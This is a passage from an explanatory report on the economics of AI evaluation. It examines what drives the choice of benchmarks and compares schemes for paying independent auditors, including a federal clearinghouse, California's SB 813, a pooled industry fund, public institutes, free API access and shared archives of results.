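The simplest alternative explanation is that researchers test what is easy to grade. Wang and colleagues think this is the main reason for the tilt towards programming, where a computer can check the answer. Convenience may also explain the material in multilingual benchmarks, since news articles are free to download and medical records aren't. Wu and colleagues found that 17% of the material came from news and 13.3% from social media, compared with 4.5% from health and 3.8% from law.

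Money can overcome some of this difficulty. Open Philanthropy was willing to pay for human graders and for tasks costing thousands of dollars to run, so its rules made convenience less of a reason to choose a task. But difficulty can't explain why developers stopped reporting environmental impacts they had reported before. Reuel and colleagues also attribute some gaps to the lack of a good method and others to developers' choice to give the subject less attention.

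Researchers' own interests can also shape what gets measured. Many people who build benchmarks write code all day, so they know what a good programming task looks like. They also want recognition. Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that leaderboards reward high scores with prestige, citations and trust, which increasingly go to well-funded industry labs. These rewards can draw a whole field towards a few tests even if no funder asks for it and no one behaves badly.

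Funders may also follow the field's existing interests. When Open Philanthropy launched its first call, it cited several existing agent benchmarks, including WebArena and GAIA, as examples of projects it would consider. SWE-bench had come out the month before, and Princeton later won a grant for tests of software engineering. The call can't have caused the earlier interest in agents or programming, though it may have prolonged it or led to harder tests. Dave and colleagues assume a similar pattern in their simulation, where funders give more money to developers with high scores, but this assumption isn't evidence of how funders behave.

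### How to find out

The best test would compare proposals that a funder narrowly accepted with ones it narrowly rejected. Suppose reviewers score each proposal out of 100 and the funder accepts those with at least 70. Proposals that score 71 and 69 are probably about equally good, so any large difference in what happens afterwards likely comes from the money. Researchers could check whether each rejected team built its benchmark anyway, switched to another topic, or found another funder. If most of the rejected teams built their proposed benchmarks a few months later, the grants had little influence on what got measured.

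One call for proposals is too small for this. The $25 million from the first call would have paid for about 17 grants averaging $1.5 million each. If 60% of rejected teams built their benchmark anyway, compared with 80% of funded teams, researchers would need about 80 teams in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They would therefore have to combine results from several funders, all of which would have to share their reviewers' scores.

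Even a large study of this kind would miss part of the influence. The rejected applicants also wrote their proposals to fit the call, so comparing them with the winners can't show how many people the call drew away from other subjects. To estimate that, researchers could count new benchmarks on a topic the call included, such as agents' hacking skills, and on a similar topic it excluded, such as whether agents refuse to hack. If both counts had been growing at the same rate before November 2023 and the first then grew faster, that would suggest the call had changed people's plans. But a famous cyberattack or a much better model around the same time could have the same effect, so it would help to repeat the comparison for several calls.

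Researchers would also need to know who paid for each benchmark. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) identified funders from the acknowledgements in published papers, but these are often incomplete and don't consistently mention help such as free computing or access to models. An academic who built a benchmark with $200,000 of donated API credits could therefore look independent of the donor. A cheaper first step would be to survey rejected applicants. Open Philanthropy already knows who they are and could ask what they built instead.

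## What other ways of paying have been proposed?

Many conflicts of interest in AI evaluation arise because developers choose the evaluators they pay. Some proposals would put a neutral body between the two, while others would use public money or make testing cheaper. The table compares six schemes by who pays, who chooses the evaluator, who owns the test items, what pressure on the evaluator remains, and whether the money funds new benchmarks or only tests of particular models. Some entries are inferences because few of these schemes are running yet.

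| Scheme | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Who owns the items | Remaining pressure | New benchmarks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Probably the auditor | To keep developers in the scheme | Only indirectly |
| California's SB 813 | Usually the company under assessment | That company | Usually the verifier | To win the next contract | Only indirectly |
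| Pooled industry fund | AI companies, perhaps with donors | The fund | Probably the assessor | To keep companies contributing | Only indirectly |
| Public institute | Taxpayers | The government | The institute | To satisfy politicians | Yes |
| Required free access | Developers, in computing | Whoever decides who qualifies | The evaluator | To stay on good terms over extra access | No |
| Shared archive of results | Whoever runs the test | Whoever runs the test | No change | To share only flattering results | No, but it can free up money |

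"Only indirectly" means that an evaluator could build new tests out of its fees, but nobody pays it specifically to do so.

### Boilers and company accounts

Other industries have tried several ways of paying inspectors. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) begins with a steam boiler that exploded at a German brewery in 1865, killing one person. More than 20 business owners then founded an association to inspect boilers, the first of Germany's TÜV inspection organisations. The association also insured the boilers, so a careless inspection could cost it money. Car insurers, which fund one of the two main American crash-test programmes, have a similar reason to want accurate results.

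In company auditing, by contrast, the company being audited pays the auditor. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, also earned millions of dollars from Enron in consulting fees. It ignored signs of fraud, and Enron's collapse destroyed thousands of jobs and pensions. Koivula and Tlaie add that research on financial audits has found such incentives systematically bias results in favour of management.

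Governments responded with closer supervision, but companies still pay their auditors. In the United States, an independent board under government oversight now supervises the auditors of public companies, and Britain makes listed companies change auditors after a set period. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission plans to ease some of the post-Enron rules, and that accounting firms are trying to protect more than $400 million in fees. Auditors earn fees from compulsory audits whether or not the audits are worth the money, so their support for a rule isn't good evidence that it works.

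AI auditors have the same interest. In November 2026, two people from auditing firms criticised a White House accord on AI. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that without rules for the market, careful auditors will lose work to careless ones. Both firms could gain from rules that keep out cheaper rivals, but the argument is still plausible. If a thorough audit for $2 million and a superficial one for $500,000 lead to the same certificate, many companies will buy the superficial one.

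### A federal clearinghouse

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to act as an intermediary between developers and auditors. It would accredit auditors against minimum standards, oversee their work and assign them to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to finance the system. The memo also calls for steady funding to help new auditing firms enter the market.

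In a hypothetical case, a developer pays the clearinghouse $2 million for an audit. The clearinghouse keeps $200,000 for its own costs, checks that none of five accredited auditors has ties to the developer, picks one at random, and pays it $1.8 million. The auditor tests the model and reports its findings without ever negotiating its fee with the developer, and the developer can't hire a friendlier firm next time.

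Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $300,000 on each audit. If the developer hired the auditor directly, a harsh report might cut the chance of a repeat contract from 90% to 30%, which would reduce the auditor's expected profit by $180,000 (60% of $300,000). With random assignment, the auditor has a one-in-five chance of getting the next audit whatever it writes, so a harsh report costs it nothing as long as the developer stays in the scheme.

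But the developer can leave the clearinghouse. If a harsh report makes it leave half the time, the auditor loses on average 50% × 20% × $300,000, or $30,000. That is a sixth of the loss under direct hiring, so assignment would remove most of the pressure on the auditor. Some of the pressure would move to the clearinghouse, which would lose the developer's whole fee. Funding the clearinghouse's basic costs from taxes would help it afford to lose a customer.

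The scheme therefore depends heavily on developers having a reason to opt in. One possible reason is that customers trust the result. A bank choosing between two similar models might prefer the one with an independent audit, and once most developers had joined, staying out would look suspicious. This works only if customers care about the risks the auditors examine. A bank would care about leaks of its data, but it might not pay extra for a model that is less useful to someone building a weapon.

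Insurance could give developers a stronger reason to pay for outside assessments. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that insurers could charge less to companies that pass credible ones. If a developer paid $20 million a year for insurance and an audit cut the price by 15%, it would save $3 million, more than the $2 million audit fee in the example. They concede that AI is harder to insure than cars, because one failure could cause damage worldwide at once. They also think clear liability laws are necessary, since a developer that doesn't expect to pay for the harm it causes has little reason to insure against it.

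A developer might also join because it needs an audit anyway. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois passed a law in July 2026 requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. If Illinois accepted audits arranged by the clearinghouse, joining would cost these developers little extra.

The main objection to an opt-in scheme is that the developers with the most to hide will stay out. Compulsory audits, as in Illinois, would address this, and developers couldn't threaten to leave the scheme. Congress could start with a voluntary scheme to find out whether the accreditation works, then make it compulsory, but this would delay scrutiny of the companies that need it most.

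A federal clearinghouse could also come under political pressure. The Federation of American Scientists itself warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. It proposes that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. This offers some protection, because a new administration couldn't replace every auditor's staff. But the administration could still pressure auditors through whoever controls accreditation, so the law would need to limit the reasons for withdrawing accreditation.

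Auditors in this scheme would also need good tests, and random assignment makes it harder for them to recover the cost of building them. A benchmark of 300 expert questions, estimated earlier at $803,400, would add about $80,000 to the cost of each audit if the auditor used it for ten audits, but about $400,000 if the auditor used it for two. The clearinghouse could solve this by buying the questions itself and lending them to whichever auditor it assigns.

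### California's SB 813

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 into law on 9 September 2026. The law creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations (full text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, the criteria for approval, and the procedures for suspending an organisation. The first approvals could come after that date.

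Under SB 813, the company being assessed may pay the verifier "at reasonable market rates", but the payment can't depend on the result. Approved verifiers must also report each year any funding changes that affect their independence. The bill doesn't stop a developer from choosing its verifier or switching to another next time, so even a verifier on a fixed fee has an incentive to please the developer to win the next contract. A clearinghouse would mostly remove that incentive.

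No company has to hire a verifier, and the final law gives developers less reason to hire one than earlier versions did. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the bill changed. Under an early version, courts would have presumed that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care unless a person injured by the model proved otherwise. Under the final version, an audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The legislature also dropped a plan for a state commission that could charge verifiers fees to cover the cost of supervising them.

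*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, by the bill's sponsor, Fathom, explains that companies would opt in to earn "a trusted signal and the legal clarity that comes with it". The final law offers much less legal clarity, which makes it safer for injured people but probably also less attractive to developers.

The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, thinks the law could still push companies into audits. If courts consider whether a company had an audit, companies may buy one to protect themselves, which would make the voluntary scheme compulsory in practice. The association opposed the bill for this reason, but people who want more outside testing may see this effect as an advantage. OpenAI, a member of the association, nevertheless supported the bill, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

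The association's objection about quality is harder to dismiss. The law sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require their methods to have been validated. Applicants propose their own benchmarks, and the agency decides how to judge them. The agency still has time to set strict criteria, and the law requires it to consider technical expertise and conflicts of interest. But it must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so the companies will have some say in who can become a verifier.

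The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. This could happen if a company used a weak audit to defeat an injured person's valid claim. California's rule that an audit isn't conclusive reduces this risk, because the injured person can still show that the auditor missed something.

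A companion law, AB 1405, will create a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, unregistered auditors can't carry out audits of whether a company's controls comply with state law. Registration may keep out some of the worst auditors, but it won't change who pays the auditors who register.

### A pooled industry fund

AI companies could also set up a neutral payer themselves. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund, to which each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The fund would select and pay the assessors and regularly rotate them among the companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, could provide the initial funding, and donors could add more.

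When Koivula and Tlaie made the proposal in July 2025, leading companies' annual capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so at 0.05% each would have paid about $10 million to $50 million. They compare this with what large American companies pay for financial audits. Capital spending has since risen sharply. The largest cloud companies' total is nearly $700 billion this year, and 0.05% of that would be about $350 million. That is more than the high estimate of $260 million for all independent evaluation, though some of the $700 billion is unrelated to general-purpose AI.

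If the fee were based on capital spending, developers that rent data centres would pay much less than those that build their own. Basing it on total spending on computing would be fairer. Anthropic spends roughly $40 billion a year on computing, so at 0.05% it would pay about $20 million.

Koivula and Tlaie expect objections under competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. In response, they propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund with advice from industry and civil society, as the Meridian Institute initially did for the Frontier Model Forum's existing AI Safety Fund. This should also make it harder for one company to steer money towards a friendly assessor.

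It wouldn't stop companies from leaving, though. Each would prefer its rivals to pay, and several might lose interest after a series of bad reports. A contract committing each company to five years of payments would give assessors some security. The fund could also keep a year's income in reserve to finish its current work if a large contributor left.

A pooled fund could pay for new benchmarks more easily than an audit fee can, because all its contributors could use the results. But the proposal is for assessments, so the fund's managers would have to set aside money for building tests. Even if no single company had any influence, the managers might avoid tests on which every contributor would do badly.

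### Public institutes and protected items

Esposito and Zhang want governments to pay for benchmarks as scientific infrastructure, with funding that keeps up with model improvement. They suggest public institutes like NIST or Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which would build and maintain tests, recruit experts and publish regular reports. The law would make the institutes independent of the companies whose models they tested.

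The institutes would keep their current items secret but publish their procedures. Outsiders would be able to see who governs the benchmark, how the institute chooses experts and checks for contamination, and when it retires items. Esposito and Zhang represent the reasoning with a model of how a benchmark's validity changes from one year to the next:

next year's validity = (1 − δ) × this year's validity + A

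Here δ is the share of validity that the benchmark loses in a year. It rises as models improve and if the items are public, since developers can then train on them. A is the validity that the institute adds by renewing the benchmark. It rises with money, access to experts and accountability, which the institute can increase by publishing its procedures.

Suppose a benchmark starts with a validity of 100 and loses 40% of what remains each year. Without renewal, its validity falls to 60 after one year, 36 after two and about 22 after three. Adding 40 each year would keep it at 100. If making the items public raised the annual loss to 60%, the same renewal would sustain only about 67, because 60% of 67 is about 40.

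The model assumes that secrecy slows the decline, although Akhtar and colleagues found no sign of this in the few private benchmarks they studied. Either way, an institute that kept its test items secret but never replaced them would end up with a useless benchmark as AI models improved.

At the earlier estimate of about $2,700 per item, replacing 120 of 300 items every year would cost $324,000 a year. Building the benchmark and maintaining it for four more years would cost about $2.1 million, so a funder that pays only the original $803,400 for construction would cover less than 40% of the five-year cost.

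NIST already runs a similar programme, the AI Technology Evaluation. According to Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, it launched in July 2026 and uses exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes the datasets as "blind", meaning developers don't see them in advance. One programme can't cover every subject, but this one shows that a public agency can offer a protected test without waiting for a new institute.

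Critics doubt that government testers are independent enough. Tech Policy Press points out that NIST's testing centre, CAISI, concentrates on national security and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. Legal independence and published procedures would address part of this criticism. An institute would also need a budget that politicians couldn't easily cut after an unwelcome result, and a remit broad enough to cover harms such as loss of privacy. Having institutes in several countries would also help, since one government couldn't easily control them all.

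### Free access as a requirement

Developers already give some evaluators free API credits, but voluntarily, and they can withdraw them. The closest existing rule to a guarantee is in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that follow the code must give external evaluators free access to test models that could pose systemic risks (Fortune, 2026). The evaluators therefore need less money from donors or from the developers themselves.

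Such a rule would cost developers very little. Running the nine HAL benchmarks eight times on one model would use about $36,000 of credits at the original prices. If 20 evaluators each did this, the total at list prices would be $720,000, or 0.14% of the cost of a $500 million training run.

The rule's value depends on who counts as an evaluator and what they may do. If the developer decides who qualifies, it can favour friendly evaluators, so access still has conditions. An accreditation body could decide instead, and California's list of approved verifiers might eventually do this. The rule should also forbid the developer from controlling what evaluators publish about its public models, because a right to free credits is much less useful if the developer can end it in response to criticism.

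Developers could reasonably object that people might waste the credits or use them for harm, as the theft of METR's credits shows. Identity checks, spending caps and alerts would reduce this risk without giving the developer control over the research. An evaluator would still need the developer's cooperation for anything beyond ordinary access, as METR did for its $400,000 investigation. Free credits don't pay anyone's salary, so they could only supplement the other schemes.

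### Sharing results

Every Eval Ever is the EvalEval Coalition's shared format for evaluation results. It comes with software that checks whether files follow the format and converts results from popular testing tools into it. Hugging Face hosts an archive of results in this format from dozens of contributors.

Suppose a developer, a university, an auditor and a newspaper each want to know how one agent performs on PaperBench. At $9,500 a run, they would spend $38,000 in total. If one of them ran the test and shared the full record, the other three would together save $28,500. They could also use the archive to get better evidence for the same money. If each paid $19,000 for two runs and shared the records, all four would have eight runs, which would cost any one of them $76,000 to produce alone.

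Hugging Face argues that using each expensive result just twice would save more money than all the methods for shortening tests combined. This seems too strong, because using every result twice would cut the cost by a factor of 2, while Ndzomga's method of dropping tasks cuts the cost of agent benchmarks by a factor of 1.8 to 3.3. Evaluators can do both, though, and sharing results has the advantage of keeping every task.

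In practice, many results won't be reusable. A university that wants to test a new scaffold can't rely on runs with an old one. Results also become outdated when a developer updates its model. If two of the four groups in the example still needed their own runs and the other two shared one, the four would pay for three runs and save $9,500 instead of $28,500.

Records from private tests are harder to share because a full record contains the questions and often reveals the answers. The owner can publish scores, costs and settings, but other researchers can't use those to check the grading or study why an agent failed. Trusted evaluators could save money by exchanging full records privately, but everyone else would still see only what the owner publishes.

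Esposito and Zhang propose a broader archive, a "benchmark observatory" that would also track item difficulty, contamination and who governs each benchmark. If it recorded funders too, researchers could use it to look for sponsorship bias. But contributing to an archive is voluntary, so a developer might upload only its best runs. Funders could require the evaluators they support to share every run, but they have less power over developers that pay for their own tests.

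An auditor also can't trust a record supplied by the company it is auditing without checking it, but it could rerun a random sample of the tasks. Rerunning two of PaperBench's 20 papers would cost about $950, compared with $9,500 for all 20, though a sample that small would reveal only a large discrepancy.
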